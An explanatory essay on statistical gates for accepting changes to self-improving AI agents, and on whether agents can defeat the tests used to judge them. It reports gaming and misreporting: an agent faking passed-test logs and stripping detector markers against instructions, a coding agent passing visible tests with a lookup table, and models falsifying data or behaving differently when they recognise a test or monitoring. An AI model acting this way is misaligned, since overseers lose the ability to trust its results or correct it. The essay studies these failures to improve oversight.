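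Feng and colleagues combined this stricter comparison with a limit on the expected number of bad approvals in any period of a given length. They used a moving period because a gate with a fixed lifetime allowance has to become stricter until hardly any update can pass. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after their symbol for an error rate. Feng and colleagues concluded that their automatic gates could not control errors indefinitely without losing a lot of improvement. They suggested that human experts could fully review the software every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic gate. That seems reasonable for software that changes once a month, but an agent that changes daily would go through about 700 versions between reviews.

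### An error budget for the whole series

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they have since revised, apply similar statistics to systems that modify themselves. Their method replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine demands with a statistical test:

1. The system proposes a candidate, and may first screen it cheaply on development data.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the rules of the test.
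3. The gate sets aside part of an error budget before it collects any results.
4. The gate runs both versions on the same fresh examples and records the difference between their scores on each one.
5. If the evidence is strong enough for the error rate that the gate set aside, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The gate has spent that part of the budget in either case.

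Let δ be the budget, the greatest acceptable chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. One way to divide it is to give the kth test an error rate of δ/[k(k+1)]. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth 0.045%. The first n shares add up to δ[1 − 1/(n+1)], which is always less than δ, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and the middle terms cancel.

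The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the error chances for each test, so there is at least a 95% chance that the gate never makes an error, however long the series continues. This holds even if the tests aren't independent and the system uses everything it has learned so far to choose its next candidate. If the gate keeps using the same score, there is also at least a 95% chance that the system's true score never falls.

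The price is a lot of testing. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the candidate is better by μ on average, and we want the gate to accept it with probability 1 − β. If α is the error rate for this test, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of paired observations n to satisfy

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 2 percentage points, μ is 0.02 and 2/μ² is 5,000. To accept the candidate 80% of the time, we set β to 0.2, so √ln(1/β) is about 1.27. At the first test α is 0.025, so √ln(1/α) is about 1.92. The two roots add up to 3.19, and squaring this and multiplying by 5,000 gives about 51,000 pairs. Only α changes at later tests:

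| Test | Error rate allowed | Pairs that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 51,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 82,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 113,000 |

The number of pairs needed grows slowly as the series goes on, but quickly as the gains get smaller. Testing for a gain of 1 point takes four times as many pairs as testing for a gain of 2 points. At one pair per day, the household agent's first test would take about 140 years, so the agent would need a good simulation of the house.

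These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which the difference between the two scores varies as widely as possible. Suppose each task is marked right or wrong, and the two versions get different results on only 10% of tasks. A test that counts only those tasks would need roughly 2,000 pairs at the first attempt and 4,300 at the tenth, for the same gain and error rates.

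Wu and colleagues used a test of this kind while training an image classifier. A simple procedure, not the classifier itself, proposed the changes. In each round, it trained three copies of the incumbent at preset learning rates, which set how far each training step adjusts the weights, and put forward the copy that did best on the development data. On 25,000 paired draws from a fixed pool of images, the first candidate was almost 12 points more accurate than the incumbent, so the gate accepted it and training continued from there. The next candidate looked 0.4 points better on the development data but showed no gain in the fresh comparison, so the gate kept the incumbent. Each comparison took about half a minute, while the training took more than four hours. An agent that needs ten minutes for each task would take almost six months to run one version on 25,000 tasks, unless it could work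 on many of them at once. Two decisions are also far too few to confirm the 5% error rate.

Simulations with many more decisions give mixed support for the budget. In one, the system had to estimate areas under curves and could change how finely it divided each curve. Wu and colleagues ran it 2,000 times with 40 proposals per run. When the gate relied on a quick screen of eight tasks, it accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of runs, and at least one harmful change in all of those runs. With full tests and an error budget, it never accepted a change that wasn't an improvement. This took about nine times as many comparisons and raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7%.

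But a gate that ran the full tests at a fixed 5% error rate, with no overall error budget, also made no errors. It used slightly fewer resources and finished with a slightly higher score. The result is therefore good evidence for following a quick screen with a full test, but not for the error budget. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate estimates of the areas, even the quick screen made no errors.

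In artificial simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with errors from between 3.4% and 4.0% to 0.2% or less. Even without the budget, the rate was far below 64%, because an average run contained only 12 useless proposals, fewer than four would pass the screen, and the tests made errors less often than their nominal 5%. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented involved useless changes rather than harmful ones. The budget also made the gate reject more good changes, so the system finished with a lower score. When even the best improvements were small, the gate accepted an average of 0.32 good changes per run with the budget and 1.30 without it.

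A strict budget makes most sense when a bad change would do serious harm or be hard to undo. If the family can go back to last week's heating schedule, accepting a useless new one does little harm.

The risk budget may also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength, a gate of this kind will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever. Larger tests may avoid this, but they need more resources. Scrivens found a similar problem with classifiers, which had to become very strict to stay within a total risk budget.

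### Tolerating a share of bad changes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that a requirement to prevent every error is too strict for agents with limited test data. Their gate, TRUST, instead controls the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by at least a chosen amount. If the gate accepts ten changes and two of them make the system at least that much worse, the share for that run is 20%.

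The researchers tested TRUST on agents that edited their own scaffolds, including how they reasoned, used memory and organised their work, while the model stayed fixed. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, which has questions that take several steps of reasoning; DROP, which tests reasoning about a paragraph's contents; and APPS, a set of programming problems. The researchers used two models on each benchmark and ran each combination five times, with 30 rounds per run. For comparison, they also tested a "greedy" gate, which accepted any candidate that scored higher than the incumbent on the validation examples.

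On average, 45.59% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier version to a later one averaged 5 percentage points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST.

The agents' final scores differed much less. The average gain was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy gate, which finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted more good changes as well as more bad ones. It accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, depending on the combination, while TRUST accepted 11% to 21%. If only the final score matters and somebody can undo a bad result, a greedy gate may do nearly as well.

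A simpler existing gate called PACE made fewer errors than TRUST in Gao and colleagues' experiments. PACE tests each change without any control over the whole series. Only 1.1% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, but its average gain was 22.4 points. TRUST's advantage over PACE in these experiments was that it accepted more useful changes.

The gates based on Wu and colleagues' method accepted only three changes across all the runs, which is not surprising with only 200 validation examples. With 200 pairs and an error rate of 2.5%, the test behind the formula above accepts a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by at least 19 points.

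TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than one would expect from the 2.78%. Gao and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 points and the limit at 30%, so the theorem guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lose 10 points or more. Bio-creep is therefore still possible, because five accepted changes could each lose 9 points without any counting as false evolution.

With TRUST, a system could also make bad changes a smaller share of the total by adding changes that do nothing. Feng and colleagues had noticed this problem with an error rate based on the number of approvals, which a developer can raise by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions. Harmless changes could also make TRUST's later tests easier to pass, because the gate allows a higher error rate, up to a maximum, as it accepts more changes. The experiments showed no sign of a steady decline,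 but the agents in them had no particular reason to exploit the gate. The average fall with TRUST was at most 0.27 points in any combination.

The guarantee also rests on two main assumptions:

- The validation examples and future tasks come from the same distribution.
- Reusing validation examples inflates a bad candidate's scores by no more than a chosen amount. TRUST demands stronger evidence to allow for this, but Gao and colleagues have no method for working out the right amount from the data. On HotpotQA with one of the models, 23% of accepted changes were not improvements when they made no allowance, and none were when they made a large one.

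A language model allocates the error budget among candidates. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well it does this, so a poor allocation may make the gate miss improvements but can't raise the false evolution rate above the limit.

### Limiting what the system can become

There is another way to deal with reused test data, which is to limit in advance what the system can turn into.

Suppose a heating schedule sets one whole-number temperature between 17 and 22 °C for each hour of the day. This allows 6²⁴ possible schedules, or nearly five billion billion. The family scores schedules from 0 to 100 on 50,000 simulated days. A standard statistical bound gives at least a 95% chance that the measured average for every one of these schedules is within 2.2 points of its true average. The agent can therefore test any number of them on the same days. If a new schedule's measured average is more than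 4.4 points higher than the old one's, the new schedule is better, even if the measurements were off by 2.2 points in opposite directions.

If the agent can instead write any program to control the heating, the bound no longer helps. For instance, a program could get an excellent score by recognising each of the 50,000 days and looking up the best settings for it, yet leave the family without heating on any other day.

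In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe the limit in terms of the capacity of the collection of all programs that the system could reach through its own changes. For programs that answer yes or no, they measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples on which the collection can produce every possible pattern of answers. Some fixed amount of data is enough to learn reliably, whatever distribution the examples come from, if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

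Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies points on a line with a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree by one at each step. Every version has a finite capacity, but without a limit on the degree, the capacity of all the versions together is infinite.

They propose a gate with two conditions:

- Validation: the candidate's measured error must be lower than the incumbent's by more than measurement error could explain, plus a margin τ.
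- Capacity: the candidate must belong to a collection with a limited capacity, which somebody has fixed before looking at the validation data.

Then, with high probability, every change that passes the gate reduces the true error by at least τ, even if the gate reuses the same validation data. This also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best program in the collection has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

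The theorem concerns the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do much better on new data than such bounds predict, so a system that exceeds the capacity limit loses the guarantee but may still work well. How to calculate a useful limit for an agent that changes its code, tools and memory together is also an open problem. A limit that is too loose would require enormous amounts of validation data, while a very strict one could rule out most of the improvements people want.

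### How far this settles the dispute

The statistical methods are not new. Wu and colleagues say this about their own method and treat Feng and colleagues' work on medical software as an important predecessor. Applying these methods to systems that rewrite themselves is recent, and researchers have mostly tested this in simulations and on short series of changes.

This is good support for extending existing practice. A gate can control errors over a long series of changes without anyone understanding how each change works, because it only compares results. But the methods offer no new principle for extending trust from one version to the next. The gate still has to test every candidate, and the error budget requires more evidence for later candidates than for earlier ones.

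The guarantees also apply to a chosen score, usually an average, so like regret bounds they can permit a rare disaster. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. The family could penalize burst pipes heavily in the score, but the test would then need enough very cold days for the problem to appear.

The gate can also fail when conditions change. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the versions' relative performance kept changing, and the gate approved updates that looked good at the time but were worse on average. The updated software averaged about 69% on each measure over the whole period, compared with 71% for software that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series assume that the data come from the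 same distribution throughout.

An agent may even change the conditions itself. If the household agent keeps the house cooler to save money, the family might buy electric heaters, and earlier records would no longer show what a schedule costs. According to Wu and colleagues, SEA, a more ambitious framework released in July 2026, combines similar tests with a broader design for agents but does not prove that the whole system is safe when the agent's own changes alter the data.

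All of these guarantees also hold only if the gate follows its rules. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget outside the part the system may modify. Wang and colleagues likewise require that the gate stay fixed, or that any change to it preserve the capacity limit. They warn that a system trying to raise its own score could otherwise have a reason to weaken the gate.

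## Whether the system controls the tests it must pass

A system that can influence its tests can defeat a gate without changing the gate's rules. Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in people by keeping testers independent of builders, who may cheat or may repeat their own mistakes in the tests. Suppose a programmer thinks the bedroom sensor reports temperatures in Celsius when it uses Fahrenheit. The heating program will contain this mistake, and any test the same programmer writes will probably contain it too, so the program will pass. Another tester might have read the sensor's manual more carefully and written a test that catches the mistake.

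### Separate builders, shared mistakes

Somebody else might also have misread it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs that people write separately also fail independently. If they did, a system could run several teams' versions of the same program and follow the majority, which would rarely be wrong. Engineers had also proposed testing two versions by running them on the same inputs and assuming that any answer they agreed on was correct. Each version would then serve as the other's test oracle, which is whatever decides if a result is correct.

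Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and checked their outputs against those of a heavily tested reference program.

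Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others got more than 99% of the tests right. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed the same test. Had the programs failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases. In two of the cases, eight programs failed.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if they do, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They thought some parts of a problem might be harder, so that different people get them wrong in the same way. They also warned that they had tested only one fairly small program, and that majority voting could still be useful, though less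 reliable than it would be if failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

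To determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of these programs wrongly calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

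Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs make, and the worst trio still failed 419 times.

### An agent that altered the evidence

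Independent tests also need evidence that the system can't alter. The self-modifying Darwin Gödel Machine got round a test by changing the evidence. Sakana AI describes its ordinary loop roughly as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent edits its own code, for example by adding a tool or changing the order in which it does things.
3. The new version attempts problems from a coding benchmark, whose tests supply its score.
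4. The new version joins the archive, and later rounds can build on it even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. At least some of this was real improvement, because a version developed using only Python problems also did better in Rust, C++ and Go.

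An agent faked a log showing that all the tests had passed, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

The researchers asked the system to fix this habit and gave it a score to improve. Their software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so if the same markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was faking tool use. Some new versions did this less often. Another removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and got a perfect score because the detector could no longer recognize the faking.

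*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't. Hiding the code helped but wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the part of the system that produced the detector's evidence. The household agent could do the same by recalibrating a bedroom sensor to read 3 °C too high. A bedroom at 13 °C would then appear to meet the 16 °C minimum, even though the agent hadn't changed that rule.

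The researchers caught the change because they kept a record of every edit. A record helps only if somebody reads it, which gets harder as the edits multiply. Ren and colleagues describe a later system, Live-SWE-Agent, that keeps rewriting its tools while it works on a task.

The same weakness has turned up in widely used benchmarks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three of them, including a checked subset of SWE-bench, without solving a single problem. The official software ran its tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted the results regardless. Engineers can prevent this by copying the agent's finished work into a clean environment and running the tests there.

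### An agent that wrote its own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that had control of the tests themselves. Each agent wrote a program to play an Atari game, along with tests for the program, and could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers also measured how well the program really played, but never showed the agent the result. GPT-5.5's programs did as follows:

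| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Its score on its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 779 for Ms. Pac-Man, still far below the human score.) Across seven models and five games, every program finished with at least 0.70 on its own tests, but 15 of the 35 played worse than random.

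The two kinds of score measure different things. A 1.00 means the program passed the tests the agent wrote, which may not have required human-level play. The hidden evaluation also included conditions the agent couldn't observe, such as a control that sometimes repeats the previous move, and some programs may have done badly because those conditions made the game harder. Still, tests that give a perfect score to a program that loses every point at Pong are useless for deciding whether to accept a program.

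An agent's own tests can miss faults even when the agent isn't cheating. It can write tests for situations its program already handles, or build the same wrong assumption into both the program and the tests. In one run on Breakout, the program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the agent's tests throughout, so the test results didn't show when the agent had overwritten a good program with a worse one.

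Guo and colleagues also give a limit on what any gate can do with the evidence available to the agent. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a change that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts a change that makes the system worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the two kinds of change show up in the evidence. It is the largest gap between them in the probability of any observable result.

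Suppose the only evidence about a new heating schedule is whether it passes all the household agent's own tests, and that 95% of harmless schedules and 85% of harmful ones do. TV is the difference between these pass rates, 0.10, so α and β must add up to at least 0.90. A gate that accepts every schedule that passes is at this limit, because it rejects 5% of the harmless schedules and accepts 85% of the harmful ones. Any other gate using the same evidence could reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. If every schedule passes, TV is 0 and no gate can do better than random guessing.

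The limit applies to any evidence, whoever produced it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove self-written tests are uninformative. But it explains why reading the results more carefully can't make up for using tests that almost everything passes.

### How much a hidden check helps

Their remedy lets the agent keep its tests but has a separate check, called SEAL, decide whether to accept each change. In each round, SEAL runs the new version and the current one on hidden games. If the new version is clearly worse, SEAL rejects it and restores the previous program and tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change.

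On Breakout, all six models averaged higher scores with SEAL than with no gate. GPT-5.5's average rose from 7.4 to 15.2, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 7.9 to 30.0. Forbidding agents to weaken their own tests was less effective, and four of the six models did worse under that rule than with no gate. Hiding SEAL's numerical scores from agents also seemed to help. One model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, averaged 35.1 when it could not see the scores and 12.7 when it could.

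But each of these averages comes from only three runs, and the results varied widely. The highest and lowest runs behind the 35.1 average were 52 points apart.

The hidden part of the check looks less important in a smaller experiment, where Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each gate. The average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and could restore the previous version, and 15.4 with SEAL. So about four fifths of the improvement came from being able to reject a change and go back. In the main experiment, where the number of attempts could differ, the gate with self-written tests did much worse than SEAL for four of the five models that completed it. The hidden check probably helps, but three runs per model are too few to establish how much.

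SEAL can also be wrong. In one run it accepted a change that raised its own measurement from 12.7 to 14.2 while the program's real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Because it accepts candidates slightly worse than the current version, small losses can add up over successive changes, a problem called bio-creep.

### Tests the agent can see

An agent may be able to pass its tests without doing the job, even if people write the tests and the agent can't edit them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Other tests, which the agents could neither see nor edit, checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

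One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up the answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent correctly applied its rule of selecting programs by their visible score, and so discarded the compiler, the better program, in favor of the lookup table.

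Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the user wanted. That seems too broad, because combining features is harder than building them separately, so an honest programmer of limited ability would show a gap too. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to accept the program, since the visible score was far too high either way.

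The obvious response is to show the agent more demanding tests. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly moved. Better visible tests are worth having, but a gate still needs some that the agent hasn't seen. (Those tests also have to resemble ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.)

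### Verifiers written by AI

People can't write the held-out tests for every task that thousands of agents take on, so Zhang and colleagues had AI write them. Their system, Veritas, uses a coding agent to write each task's verifier, a program that later judges other agents' attempts. The coding agent sees the task and its starting files but no correct solution. It writes the verifier before any attempts exist, so it can't adjust the verifier to suit one.

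Veritas also tells the agent what evidence the verifier will receive and which of it to trust. An agent that handles bookings can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything, but the booking database will show what happened. If the agent's message and the database both bear on a requirement, the verifier relies on the database. This is a sensible precaution against faked logs if the agent can't edit the database directly.

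The researchers compared the AI-written verifiers with the benchmarks' official ones, after removing tasks whose official verifier they found faulty. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer service conversations, 0.72 on software repairs, 0.55 on scientific computing and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands.

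When the AI-written verifiers made mistakes, it was usually because they were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the solutions known to be correct. Using verifiers like these to screen changes would block many bad changes, but it would also reject more than half of the good ones. Official verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions.

Tests written by people are a fairly low standard for comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that a screening of 1,699 SWE-bench problems by 93 developers led to the removal of 68.3%, often because a test might reject a valid solution. A year after 500 of the remaining problems were released as a set, 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

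It is too early to rely on Veritas as a gate. Nobody has tested its verifiers inside a self-improvement loop, where an agent has many chances to find a verifier's weak points. Most of the attempts in the experiments were also artificial, such as a correct solution with one line missing, and real attempts may be harder to judge. Veritas went through its own self-improvement loop, and the researchers kept four edits from 32 rounds of proposals. The loop accepted an edit only if the new verifiers agreed better with the official verdicts, so this process also relied on an outside standard.

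### Whether one AI can check another

A developer can easily make an AI reviewer organisationally independent by using a different company's model, giving it no access to the builder's notes, and not rewarding it for approving the work. But the experiment by Ron and colleagues suggests that on the hard parts of a problem, the reviewer will often make the same mistakes as the builder.

Adding AI reviewers helps much less if they share the agent's mistakes. Suppose 1% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer misses one fault in ten. If the misses are random, one change in 1,000 is faulty and gets through. A second reviewer of the same kind reduces this to one in 10,000. But suppose half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the agent and both reviewers share. The reviewers will miss all of those, so at least five changes in 1,000 will be faulty and get through,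 and more reviewers with the same misunderstanding wouldn't help. The developer may not notice, because each reviewer would still miss only one fault in ten in a trial that used other kinds of fault.

Evidence from trying a change on a real problem is likely to help more than another reviewer. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that improves another agent's scaffold and may also rewrite its own methods for doing so. When the model could only read records of past attempts, the final scaffold solved 31.8% of the test problems, no better than the original's 34.0%. When it could also try a draft on a real problem before submitting it, the final scaffold solved 41.1%. *VERSE* ran each version of the experiment only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

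The same paper proves why rereading has limits. Suppose a failure has two possible causes that need different repairs. Let λ be the probability of the first cause before anyone looks at the evidence, and let β₀ measure how much the evidence overlaps, from 0 if it reveals the cause to 1 if it fits both equally well. However well somebody analyses that evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

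λ(1 − λ)β₀²

If the causes are equally likely and the overlap is 0.8, the chance is at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64, or 16%. Running the program again can reduce the chance by adding new evidence, but asking a second model to read the same records can't. In *VERSE* the model chose what to run, but it couldn't change how the researchers evaluated the final scaffold or see the contents of the problems they used to select it.

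A second AI that reads the household agent's report on the bedrooms adds much less evidence than a thermometer the agent can't recalibrate. A proof checker is also a useful source of evidence because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgment.

Developers can also measure how often the builder and the reviewer are wrong together, as Knight and Leveson did, and compare the result with what independence would predict. This requires an oracle that is right when both are wrong. Knight and Leveson pointed out that all 27 programs and their reference program could have contained the same fault, though this was very unlikely, and that their million tests could not have revealed it. A shared fault is much more plausible if an AI with the same training writes the program, the review and the reference answers, so at least some of those answers have to come from measurements or from people who know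 the job.

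## Whether the system behaves the same when it is tested

Hiding the tests stops a system from learning the answers, but a system that can tell it is being tested may still behave differently than it does in use. Thermostats don't have this problem because they work the same way whether or not someone is testing them.

Suppose the household agent exceeds its permissions in 5% of real tasks, and engineers give it 1,000 test tasks. It recognises 800 as tests and behaves well in all of them. It takes the other 200 for real tasks and exceeds its permissions in 5% of those, or 10. The engineers therefore measure a failure rate of 1%, one fifth of the true rate.

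More generally, let p be the failure rate in real use, r the share of tests that the model recognises, and q its failure rate in the tests it recognises. The engineers will measure

(1 − r)p + rq

In the example, the agent never fails a test it recognises (q = 0). But a model that recognises a test may instead be careless, because the test seems to have no real consequences. If the agent failed 10% of the tests it recognised, the engineers would measure a failure rate of 9%, nearly twice the true rate.

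This can mislead an acceptance gate even if the gate runs both versions on the same tests. Suppose the incumbent fails in 5% of real tasks and recognises 20% of tests as tests, while the candidate fails in 8% and recognises 80%. If both behave well whenever they recognise a test, the gate measures failure rates of 4% for the incumbent and 1.6% for the candidate, so it accepts the worse version. An error budget doesn't prevent this, because it controls errors due to chance and this error is systematic.

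### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can ask models whether they recognize a test. In a 2025 study covered in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. All the models labeled too many transcripts as tests. Those models are now old, and a more basic problem with this method is that the question itself can make a model suspect a test.

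Researchers now often search a model's written reasoning, which it produces before it acts or answers, for remarks that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. OpenAI warned that models' improving ability to recognise evaluations might confound the results of their joint work.

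OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent rates for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, and for some earlier models:

| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, "max" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
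| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The real coding work behind the simulation | Several | 0.76% |

Astra mentioned tests more often than its predecessors did, and far more often in Apollo's tests than in simulations based on ordinary work. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

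These rates count recognition only when a model writes it down. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. This makes it hard to correct a test result for recognition. If the household agent mentioned a test in only 40% of runs, engineers who took this as the full recognition rate would correct their measured 1% to about 1.7%, when the true figure is 5%.

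### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, so a high rate of recognition doesn't show that the test results are wrong. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test checks whether an agent respects a warning it encounters while working.

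All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Awareness of being tested may not explain the gaps, because when Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its success rate didn't change significantly. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for the right objective and a wrong one.

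The models' own guesses about the test's purpose fit this pattern. When a model guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in the material an agent reads, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. The tests were only approximately matched to real situations, and six models is a small sample.

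Astra's system card reports results from a test of the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the restriction in 64% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in 19%. Astra may respect warnings more, or it may be better at guessing what the test is for. Nobody can tell which from those two figures.

Other models look better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's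 finding, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

Cues about monitoring can have a similar effect. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten models, several of them small or old, faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. The average gap in rule-following between "monitored" and "unmonitored" prompts ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

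Even a very low failure rate can be hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If the rate fell from 36% to 0.17% only because Astra recognised it was being tested, it would have had to recognise this in about 99.5% of the runs. That is roughly twice the share of Apollo's tests in which it mentioned being tested. So either Astra is less inclined to falsify data, or it recognises many tests without saying so. The first seems more likely to explain at least some of the drop. But Apollo, which had only three days for its testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

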